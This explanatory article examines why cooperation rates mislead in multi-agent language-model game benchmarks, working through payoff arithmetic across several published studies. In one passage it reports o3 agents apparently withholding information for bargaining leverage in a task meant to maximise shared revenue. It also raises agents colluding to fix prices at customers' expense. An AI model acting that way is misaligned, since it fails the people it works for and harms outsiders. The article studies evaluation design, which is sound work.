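# Cooperation Rate as a Misleading Success Metric in Multi-Agent AI Evaluations

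## What a cooperation rate measures

Researchers who study how AI agents behave together often put several of them into a game and count how often they cooperate. An agent here is a program, now usually built on a language model, that chooses its own actions. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions, or of available resources, that goes to the action the test's designers labelled cooperative, and many evaluations treat a higher rate as the better result. But a group that cooperates 90% of the time may do better or worse than one that cooperates 40% of the time, depending on how the labelled action affects the agents' payoffs and anyone else. The cooperation rate measures neither effect.

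The cooperation rate comes in two forms, and *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) uses both to test nine language models in business dilemmas with a moral side. When an agent has two options, the rate is the share of rounds in which it chooses the cooperative one. When it can give any amount, the rate is the average share of its budget that it gives. An agent that gives 5 of its 20 tokens every round therefore scores 25%, the same as an agent with two options that cooperates in one round out of four.

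*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in games where players can cooperate, traces the testing of AI agents in these games to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began in 1979. According to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015), those tournaments ranked programs by total points, not by how often they cooperated. Reporting a cooperation rate is an older practice that comes from experiments on people. *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave, 1960) compared levels of cooperation between experiments, and *The Cooperation Databank*, a catalogue of 2,636 human studies published between 1958 and 2017, included only studies that reported mean cooperation or the figures needed to compute effect sizes.

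### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each player can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants the outcome of that combination.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. Each robber gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if both confess than if both stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred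 times.

Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs, with A's payoff first in each pair:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore A's dominant action, meaning that it gives A more whatever B does. The game is symmetric, so defecting is B's dominant action too. Joint defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Moving from joint defection to joint cooperation would raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 2. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all are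 better off if all cooperate than if none do.

Does more cooperation always mean a larger total? With these numbers, yes. The pair earns 2 when nobody cooperates, 3 when one player does and 4 when both do, because cooperating costs a player 1 and brings the other player 2. But the definition of the game doesn't guarantee it. Write T for the payoff to a lone defector, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for a lone cooperator. A prisoner's dilemma requires only that T > R > P > S. For the total to rise with every additional cooperator, it must also be true that

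2P < T + S < 2R.

If T rises from 3 to 6 in the table above, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but T + S is now 6 while 2R is 4. Two players who take turns defecting then average 3 each per round, while two who always cooperate get 2 each, so both players do better with a cooperation rate of 50% than with one of 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers exclude such cases by adding a condition on R to the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, while others allow them.

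The trust game, also in *CoopEval*, is another case where the cooperation rate doesn't determine the total payoff. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the return. If the investor invests, the players get 10 each when the partner shares, and 0 and 20 when the partner keeps everything. If the investor holds back, they get 6 and 2, or 4 and 4, depending on the partner's choice. The total is 20 with investment and 8 without it, whatever the partner does. Sharing only moves money between the players, so the whole gain comes from investing. A pair in which only the investor cooperates earns 20, and a pair in which only the partner cooperates earns 8, though both have a cooperation rate of 50%.

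Tewolde and colleagues report that certain conditions raised "the frequency of cooperation (and thus collective welfare)". More cooperation does raise collective welfare in their prisoner's dilemma, but in their trust game this is true of only one of the two players' decisions. They also publish average payoffs, so readers can check the effect on welfare.

### A public goods game with four agents

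Most tests with more than two agents use some version of the public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool, the experimenter multiplies the pool, and everyone gets an equal share of the result whether or not they contributed. Take four agents with 20 tokens each. Agent i contributes cᵢ tokens and keeps the rest. Call the sum of the four contributions C and the multiplier m. Agent i's payoff is

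20 − cᵢ + (m/4)C.

Adding up the four payoffs gives the group's total. The agents start with 80 tokens between them, they give up C, and they get back four shares of (m/4)C, which is mC. So

total = 80 − C + mC = 80 + (m − 1)C.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) used groups of four students and an m of 1.6, values that have since become a classroom standard. With these values, one contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, of which each agent receives 0.4. The contributor gives up 1 token and gets 0.4 back, losing 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Contributing nothing is the dominant action because this loss is the same whatever the others do, and in the only Nash equilibrium all four agents keep everything. Yet the group gains 0.6 on every token contributed.

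An exercise in CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, teaching material for economics students, shows a player's incentive to keep their tokens. When the other three players contribute 12 tokens in total, a player who contributes all 20 of their own ends the round with 12.8 tokens, and a player who contributes none ends it with 24.8.

If each agent contributes either everything or nothing, the game has five possible results:

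| Agents contributing all 20 | Cooperation rate | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each non-contributor | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 25% | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 2 | 50% | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 3 | 75% | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 100% | 32 | – | 128 |

Each non-contributor has 20 more tokens than each contributor in every row that has both kinds of agent. The total rises by 12 from each row to the next.

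In this game, the cooperation rate determines the group's total. A group that contributes 90% of its tokens puts 72 into the pool and ends with 123.2, while a group that contributes 40% puts in 32 and ends with 99.2. More generally, if r is the cooperation rate written as a fraction, then C is 80r and the total is 80 + 48r. Being able to calculate the total from the rate is a good reason to like the metric. The metric is also convenient. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay from a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, counts it as a benefit of such games that experimenters can sort the results fairly easily into cooperative and uncooperative ones.

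The equivalence holds only if m is greater than 1 (below 1, every contribution shrinks the total) and the agents' only choice is how much to contribute. It also applies only to the group's total, not to how the tokens are distributed. At a rate of 50%, two agents could have given everything and two nothing, leaving them with 16, 16, 36 and 36 tokens, or all four could have given half, leaving each with 26. Both groups total 104, and whether they did equally well depends on how much weight one gives to equality.

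### Actions, payoffs and welfare

A score can measure what the agents did, what they received, or what happened to everyone their choices affected. A cooperation rate measures what they did. In the bare four-agent game, the rate is enough to calculate what they received, but it is not enough once the agents can spend or lose tokens in other ways.

In Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiment, players saw what the others had contributed after each round and could pay to punish them. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings from that round by a tenth, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. In groups that were reshuffled every round, players contributed an average of 11.5 tokens out of 20 with punishment and 3.7 without, or rates of 57.5% and 18.5%. By the payoff formula, that difference should have raised earnings by about a fifth before the costs of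 punishment. In the first round, however, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it, because the fines and the cost of imposing them exceeded the gain from extra contributions. The reshuffled groups needed nine rounds to come out ahead, while groups with fixed membership were ahead by the fourth. By the tenth and final round, the gain was about 10% for reshuffled groups and 20% for fixed ones. An experimenter who stopped after three rounds and looked only at contributions would have called punishment a success, even though players were still earning less than they would have without it.

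Language models show the same gap. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Agents could join an institution whose members could reward or punish one another. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, contributed 14.88 tokens on average, while those on the larger GPT-4o contributed 13.71. But the GPT-4o-mini agents earned 41.40 tokens a round, compared with 48.07 for the GPT-4o agents. Agents on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, 18.71 tokens, but also earned less than those on GPT-4o, at 46.83.

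Punishment probably accounts for most of the difference in payoffs between the two OpenAI models. A reward token costs the giver 1 token and brings the receiver 1, so the group loses nothing. A punishment token costs the giver 1 and the target 3, so the group loses 4. GPT-4o's agents gave almost no punishments, while GPT-4o-mini's gave about one for every two rewards. The paper gives the payoff when everyone free-rides as 40 tokens, made up of the 20-token endowment and another 20 for sanctions. On that basis, contributions alone would have given the GPT-4o-mini agents about 48.9 tokens each and the GPT-4o agents about 48.2. GPT-4o's agents ended with almost exactly that amount, while GPT-4o-mini's ended 7.5 tokens below theirs.

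Whether it helps to report a payoff next to the cooperation rate depends on whose payoff it is and what the experimenters compare it with. Backmann and colleagues published both numbers. Their payoff score places an agent's own earnings in each round between the worst and the best it could have got against the opponent's move. In a social dilemma, full cooperation earns the worst result and full defection the best, so the score is little more than 100 minus the cooperation rate. The two figures add up to between 98 and 101 for all nine models, with and without a moral framing of the games. With the moral framing, GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rate rose from 32.8% to 76.3% and its payoff score fell from 67.7% to 24.4%. That fall is not separate evidence that cooperating made things worse. Neither figure includes what the opponent gained from the agent's cooperation, so readers can't tell from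 them whether the two players together came out ahead.

A recorded action also does not show why the agent took it. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that an agent may "cooperate" only because it is not competent enough to pursue its own goal, which would give false reassurance about how a more capable agent would act. Newer models seem able to recognize the incentive to defect. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games with no added mechanism to support cooperation, all the modern models they tested defected throughout.

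When judging a system, welfare means how well off all the affected parties end up, including any who are not players. In one of Backmann and colleagues' scenarios, two companies train competing language models, and each chooses whether to use its customers' data in ways that violate their privacy. Each company's payoff is one unit of profit per new user. The customers are affected by these choices but make none of them, and their loss of privacy affects the payoffs only through the users both companies lose if both are caught. In this scenario, the action labelled cooperative happens to protect the customers. In the original prisoner's dilemma story, cooperation works against the outsider. Two robbers who both stay silent have a cooperation rate of 100% and achieve their best joint result, but the payoffs do not include the losses of the bank they robbed.

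## Find out what a benchmark's score counts

A cooperation benchmark may score agents by how often they choose a cooperative action, whether a shared resource survives, how many tasks they finish or what they earn. A group can do well on one score and badly on another, so a reader needs to know each benchmark's formula before comparing results.

### Four kinds of score

Two older test suites shaped many of the current ones. Melting Pot (2021) placed agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) in games with unfamiliar partners and scored them by their average reward. GovSim (2024) had language models harvest a shared resource and counted the share of runs in which the resource never ran out. No model's share exceeded 54%. This survival score doesn't measure how much the agents harvested, so a group that takes and earns almost nothing would still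 get a perfect score.

Melting Pot led to the Concordia contest, which also paired agents with unfamiliar partners but used language models in text-based scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Several GovSim researchers later worked on the public goods study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where agents contribute to a common pool instead of harvesting from one.

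*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) also report cooperation rates. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) instead counts completed tasks, and *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures the total payoff to all players.

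| Test | What it counts | Headline formula |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Cooperative actions | Average tokens contributed per agent per round, out of 20 |
| Li and Shirado | Cooperative actions | Cooperative choices ÷ trials |
| Affonso | Cooperative actions | Cooperative rounds ÷ all rounds, averaged over trials of ten games |
| Concordia contest | Cooperative actions | Agents playing jointly cooperative strategies ÷ all agents |
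| GovSim | Resource survival | Runs in which the resource never ran out ÷ all runs |
| Yadav and colleagues | Task completion | Tasks completed ÷ tasks completed under perfect play |
| Willis and colleagues | Payoffs | (U − Umin) ÷ (Umax − Umin) |
| Melting Pot | Payoffs | Average reward of the agents under test |

In the formula from Willis and colleagues, U is the sum of all players' payoffs over all rounds, and Umin and Umax are the lowest and highest sums the game allows.

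### Counting cooperative choices

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's reasoning models gave fewer tokens on average than Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model that gave 18.71. o1-mini gave 5.39, o1-preview gave 9.24, and o3-mini gave 9.28, 11.07 and 12.57 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Three of these five set-ups gave less than half as much as Llama. The researchers ran o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once because of their cost.

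Of the five, the o3-mini agents at high effort contributed the most but earned the least. They earned 36.95 tokens a round, which is below the 40 of a group where everybody free-rides. They also handed out nearly nine punishments for every ten rewards. The o1-mini agents contributed less than half as much and earned 39.83.

Li and Shirado found a sharper split with a simpler design. Four players each put all or none of their 100 points into a pool that was then doubled. In 100 one-shot trials, GPT-4o contributed 96 times and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed 20 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed 100 times and its "Thinking" version only twice, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet only dropped from 99 to 93 with extended thinking. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 reasoning steps before deciding, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%.

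Groups then played ten rounds, in which all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740. In a bare public goods game, earnings measure nearly the same thing as the cooperation rate, so these totals add little separate evidence about welfare. They are 98% and 18.5% of the 4,000 points that full cooperation would add over ten rounds, in line with GPT-4o's almost constant cooperation and o1's rate of about 20%.

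Affonso is less clear about what its cooperation rates measure. The study covers 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. The models behaved similarly to one another in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's opening figure labels these as prisoner's dilemma rates, but according to the supplementary material they pool ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others.

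More cooperation doesn't raise the total payoff in all ten games, or even in all four prisoner's dilemmas. As the previous section explained, the total rises with every additional cooperator only if 2P < T + S < 2R. The standard version, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, meets this condition. In the "harsh" version T is 7, so two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 each per round, compared with 3 for two who always cooperate. In the "medium" version the two patterns tie, and in the "mild" one a lone cooperator adds nothing to the total. In the El Farol bar game, also one of the ten, going out is rewarded only when fewer than 60% of players go, so the best action for the group depends on what the others do.

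The Concordia contest applied the same kind of count to open-ended conversation. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on Gemma 2, a small Google model. The organisers placed them in five kinds of scenario, such as friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit and workers deciding whether to strike. Copies of the submitted agent made up most of the population in some runs and a minority in others. The designers had classed each scenario's strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative, and the protocol scores an agent by the proportion of the population that plays jointly cooperative strategies.

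Smith and colleagues write that this lets them avoid the well-known problems of comparing people's welfare. But the labels still contain a judgement about welfare. Workers who all strike may win higher wages, and a count of cooperating workers leaves out what the boss pays. Even on the contest's own measure, the agents scored well below the maximum. They averaged 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum, and only five did significantly better than the baseline "rational agent". Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the final ones.

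### Counting results

Yadav and colleagues removed the dilemma. Ten agents, all running on the same model, spend 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents can request and send information without penalty, senders keep a copy of what they send, and a public directory lists who holds what. Every agent is told to maximise the system's overall revenue. A scripted policy requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished tasks immediately. It completes 204 tasks on average, and a model's score is the number of tasks it completes as a percentage of 204.

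OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the optimum and the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 79%. The study's closest measure to a cooperation rate is its response rate, the percentage of requests that get a truthful answer. This rate is a poor guide to output. GPT-4.1-mini answered 77% of requests and reached 6% of the optimum, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 52% and reached 46% of the optimum.

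To find out whether the weak groups were unwilling to help or just bad at the job, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it was able to ask for information and submit tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. The paper concludes that o3 was withholding information. In support, it reports explicit talk of withholding or bargaining leverage in 39% of o3's private reasoning notes and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task almost tripled o3's output.

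The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when the requests became automatic. Perhaps the large number of requests changed how it behaved, in which case the automated and ordinary versions measure different things.

Willis and colleagues asked three models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code, which made it cheap to run groups of up to 256 agents. In their public goods game, the payoff score equals the cooperation rate exactly. Their collective risk game is different. A player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. With four players, the payoffs are:

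| Contributors | Cooperation rate | Total payoff | Payoff score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 14% |
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 10 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 9 | 86% |
| 4 | 100% | 8 | 71% |

Ranking by cooperation rate would put the last row first. This mistake matters in practice because all three models contributed more than the group needed when most of the group's strategies came from prompts for collective-minded play.

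### The same model in different set-ups

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, and their rates differ enormously. The table converts contributions into percentages of the endowment.

| Model | Repeated public goods game with sanctions (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Ten games pooled (Affonso) | One-shot public goods game (Li and Shirado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 20% | – |
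| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 50% | – |
| GPT-4o | 69% | – | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 31% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 37% | 0% |

Even the ranking of models changes between studies. Llama is well ahead of GPT-4o-mini in one study and well behind it in another. DeepSeek-V3 gives slightly more than GPT-4o when agents can reward and punish each other, but far less in a single round. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, which may explain a little of the variation, but gaps of 40 to 70 points must come mostly from differences between the tests.

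The table also weakens the claim that reasoning makes models less cooperative. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, cooperated less than V3 in the one-shot game but slightly more in the pooled games. In Affonso, turning on thinking barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate, from 39.8% to 39.3%. Reasoning may well lower cooperation in a one-shot game with strangers, but these results don't support a general rule.

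Changing the instructions can change a cooperation rate as much as changing the model does. In the public goods game run by Willis and colleagues, strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68% of the time when the prompt asked for a collective attitude, and 8% when it asked for a selfish one. The rate also varied by game, even with the same collective instructions, from 79% in the collective risk game to 51% in a game about harvesting a shared resource.

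The number of rounds, and whether the agents know it, has a large effect on how often some models cooperate. Affonso told the models they would play ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1, 54% in round 9 and never in round 10, when nobody could retaliate. It averaged 56%. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 100% of the time in round 1 and 57% in round 10. The gap between the two models would therefore be 13 points in a test that recorded only opening moves and 57 points in one that recorded only final moves.

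A model's partners also affect its cooperation rate, and this influence is the easiest to overlook. In Affonso, the nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. The 16 others, mostly cheaper models like Haiku 4.5, also played against each other and against copies of themselves. Most models return cooperation and punish defection, so a model gets a higher cooperation rate when its partners cooperate more.

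The paper's supplementary tables make it possible to estimate how much this matters. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. For Haiku the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. But the partner had just cooperated in 72% of Opus's rounds and in only 50% of Haiku's. From round 2 onwards, this gives overall rates of about 68% for Opus and 37% for Haiku. If Opus had faced Haiku's mix of moves, its rate would have been

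0.50 × 92.8% + 0.50 × 4.5% ≈ 49%.

The gap between the two models shrinks from 31 points to 12. The correction is rough because a partner's moves partly depend on how the model has treated it. Still, the smaller gap casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. GPT-5 Nano's place at the bottom of the ranking is more secure, because it cooperated about 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

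Finally, the cooperation rate for the same strategies depends on which situations researchers average over. Willis and colleagues averaged over every possible history of opponents' moves in a seven-round game, including many that would rarely occur in play. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish strategies cooperated 14% of the time in the public goods game, not much more than the 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini's. But when each set of selfish strategies played among themselves, Gemini's groups kept a good payoff score and GPT's came close to the worst possible one. The payoff score in this game equals the cooperation rate, so Gemini's selfish strategies must have cooperated with each other far more than 14% of the time.

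### How much a cooperation rate can predict

There are still good reasons to measure cooperation. Games take few resources to run, and researchers can compare the results with decades of experiments on people. Affonso cites reviews in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributed an average of 37.7% of their endowment in public goods games. Researchers can also calculate a cooperation rate without agreeing on how to weigh one party's gains against another's.

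The best evidence that such scores are useful comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026). The researchers ran 41 open-weight models through six economic games. They then put the same models in four teams of two or three agents, which analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report on a shared budget. Another language model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. Behaviour in the games predicted the grades even after the researchers controlled for model size and three benchmarks of general ability. One pass through all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task. A reliable profile needed about 20 passes, which take about as long as three science runs.

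That is a useful result for anyone who has to choose a model for a team. It does not show that more cooperative models do better work. This table gives the direction of each association when a model behaves more cooperatively in the game, by the paper's own description of what success in that game requires:

| More cooperative behaviour | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving more to the group in a public goods game | Lower | Higher | Lower |
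| Making more effort when the weakest effort sets the payoff | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Giving more to avert a shared loss | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Taking less from a common resource | Higher | Lower | No clear link |
| Taking less when members can punish each other | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Taking less from a shared production budget | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The last game is the only one in which all three grades point in the same direction, and its cooperative choice isn't simply to take less. Players draw on the budget to improve their own work, and the game multiplies the quality of all members' work together, so a single zero ruins the group's output. If nobody takes anything, everyone fails. By the game's formula, a five-member group whose players all take the same amount succeeds only if each takes at least about 6 of a possible 10. Groups that take more still succeed,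 but every extra unit lowers the payoff of the player who takes it. The best behaviour is therefore to take just enough for the group to succeed, and a simple rate of restraint would be a poor measure of that.

There are also statistical reasons for caution. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model has only one profile, so there are effectively 41 cases for estimating the effects of six games and five measures of ability. The prediction equation has no term for differences between models that these measures miss, which probably makes the reported margins of error too narrow. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a predictive association, not a causal one.

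They found no clear difference in the games between thinking models and others. Their largest model has 70 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems. It also comes from teams with a shared goal and synthetic data, where nobody outside the team had anything to lose. It gives no reason to expect a cooperative profile to predict good outcomes when the agents are competitors who could agree to raise prices.

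### What developers report

Affonso argued in April 2026 that the capability benchmarks and safety evaluations then in use did not measure cooperative disposition, and that no deployment framework tracked how it changed between versions. A buyer who replaces one model with another could therefore get very different behaviour without warning. In Affonso's study, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini when tested against the same kinds of partner.

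Even published rates need checking. In the paper's own figures, defection rose from 49.7% with GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Yet the paper warns that a company upgrading from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

### Questions to ask of a reported rate

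- Which action did the designers label cooperative, and who gains or loses when an agent chooses it?
- Is the rate a share of decisions, tokens, agents or runs?
- What would a group have to do to score 100%, and would another pattern of play leave it better off?
- Which games went into the average, and does the ranking of models hold in each of them?
- Did every model face the same partners, and were these copies of itself, other models or fixed programs?
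- What did the prompt say about the agent's goal, and did the agent know when the game would end?
- How many independent runs produced the figure?
- Did the researchers record payoffs for the same runs, including the effects on people who were not players?

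## Check that cooperating creates value

A cooperation rate is informative only if the cooperative action does some good, and the payoff rules of a test usually show whether it does. In the four-agent public goods game, a contributed token costs the giver 1 and comes back to the group as m tokens. Suppose that each token also does harm worth h to outsiders, the people whom the agents' choices affect but who make no choices themselves. If a token counts the same whoever gains or loses it, total welfare is

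80 + (m − 1 − h)C,

where C is still the sum of the contributions. Contributing creates value when m is greater than 1 + h. When m is smaller, each token is a value-destroying contribution, meaning that it costs the giver more than it yields to all affected parties together.

A selfish agent gets m/4 tokens back for each token it gives, so it contributes only when m is above 4, whatever happens to outsiders. The table shows four versions of the game in which every agent contributes all 20 tokens.

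| Version | m | h | Players' total | Total welfare | What selfish agents would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dilemma | 1.6 | 0 | 128 | 128 | Nothing |
| Shrinking pool | 0.8 | 0 | 64 | 64 | Nothing |
| Harm to outsiders | 1.6 | 1 | 128 | 48 | Nothing |
| No dilemma | 5 | 0 | 400 | 400 | Everything |

The cooperation rate is 100% in every row, and a group that gave nothing would have a total of 80. With a shrinking pool or harm to outsiders, full cooperation is therefore the worst possible result, and four agents who keep everything reach the best one. In the version without a dilemma, an agent gets back 1.25 tokens for each one it gives, so a rate of 100% doesn't show that it would give anything up for the others.

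Harm to outsiders is the hardest problem to spot because the players' payoffs are the same as in the ordinary dilemma. An evaluator who recorded earnings as well as contributions would see 128 with or without the harm. With m at 1.6, any harm above 0.6 per token is enough to outweigh the players' gain. Harm can also occur when agents have no selfish reason to withhold contributions. If m and h are both 5, selfish agents contribute everything and earn 400, outsiders lose 400, and total welfare falls from 80 to 0.

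### When taking turns beats mutual cooperation

As the first section showed, two players who take turns defecting can do much better than two who always cooperate. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector might get 10 points, a lone cooperator 0, two cooperators 3 each and two defectors 1 each. A round with one cooperator then produces 10 points in total, and a round with two produces 6.

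| Pattern of play | Cooperation rate | Average payoffs per round | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 100% | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| The players take turns defecting | 50% | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| One always cooperates, the other always defects | 50% | 0 and 10 | 10 |
| Each player tosses a fair coin every round | 50% | 3.5 and 3.5 | 7 |
| Both always defect | 0% | 1 and 1 | 2 |

Three of these pairs have a cooperation rate of 50%. In one, the players have found the best fair arrangement; in another, one player takes everything; and in the third, the players act at random. Taking turns is arguably the most cooperative pattern, since each player has to trust the other to accept 0 in the next round, but it scores only 50% on a test that counts cooperative choices.

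### What cooperation adds in CoopEval

The same arithmetic can be applied to CoopEval, a published benchmark. Tewolde and colleagues describe its four games as ones in which an action lowers the player's own payoff but raises collective welfare by much more. Their payoff tables show that this is true of only some of the actions labelled cooperative.

| Game | Total if all defect | Total if all cooperate | What a cooperative choice adds to the total |
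|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Public goods game, three players, m = 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Trust game | 8 | 20 | 12 for investing, 0 for sharing the return |
| Traveler's dilemma | 4 | 10 | 2 for each step that raises the lower number, otherwise 0 |

As the first section explained, sharing in the trust game creates no value by itself, but an investor who expects the trustee to share has a reason to invest.

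In the traveler's dilemma, each of two players picks a number from 2 to 5. If they pick the same number, each gets that amount. If not, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. The bonus and the penalty cancel out, so the total is always twice the lower number. If one player picks 5 and the other picks 2, the first has made the most cooperative choice available, but the total is only 4, the same as if both had picked 2. If both pick 4, the total is 8, though neither made the most cooperative choice.

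In the paper's story for this game, two sellers each set a target price, and cooperating means keeping it high. The sellers' joint profit rises from 4 to 10 when both choose the top price, but the payoff table leaves out the customers, and much of the extra profit presumably comes from them. If customers lose exactly what the sellers gain, cooperation creates no value, and if some also stop buying, it destroys value. The models never saw this story, because the prompts present only actions with neutral labels, numbers and points. Their choices therefore can't show how they would act if they knew that customers were paying, as customers do in price-fixing.

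### How CoopEval tries to produce cooperation

The benchmark's main purpose is to compare ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. Tewolde and colleagues tested six set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model, all now well behind the best available. They told each one to maximise its own points. Every possible combination of models played each game three times, except under reputation, where partners had to change. Each model made 8,586 decisions. The researchers compared the unmodified games with four kinds of mechanism:

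- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see a new partner's record. A more detailed version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** A player can hand its move to a mediator, which acts for everyone who delegates and bases its action on how many did.
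- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to one another that depend on the actions they take.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players then voted on which one to use.

Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a cooperator gains a player 1 point in that round. If the game repeats and the partner responds by defecting from then on, the defector loses 1 point in every later round. With an 80% chance of another round after each one, that is four more rounds on average. With reputation, future partners may also defect against a player who has defected before. A mediator can act for the players who delegate to it, cooperating if both do and defecting if only one does, so that neither gains by refusing to delegate. A contract can require a defector to give the other player 2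 points, so that cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does and defecting earns 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every player prefers an outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts can sustain that outcome as an equilibrium. Repetition and the detailed form of reputation can too, if another round is likely enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that players will reach that outcome, since universal defection remains an equilibrium, and it doesn't account for effects on outsiders. In the four-agent game with m at 1.6 and h at 1, every player prefers full contribution, which gives each of them 32 tokens, to no contribution, which gives each of them 20. The theorem therefore applies, and a mechanism that worked perfectly would reduce total welfare from 80 to 48.

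### What the mechanisms achieved

The paper reports payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all choose the most cooperative action. The table gives the paper's averages over the four games and each game's raw payoffs converted to the same scale.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
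| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, detailed | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
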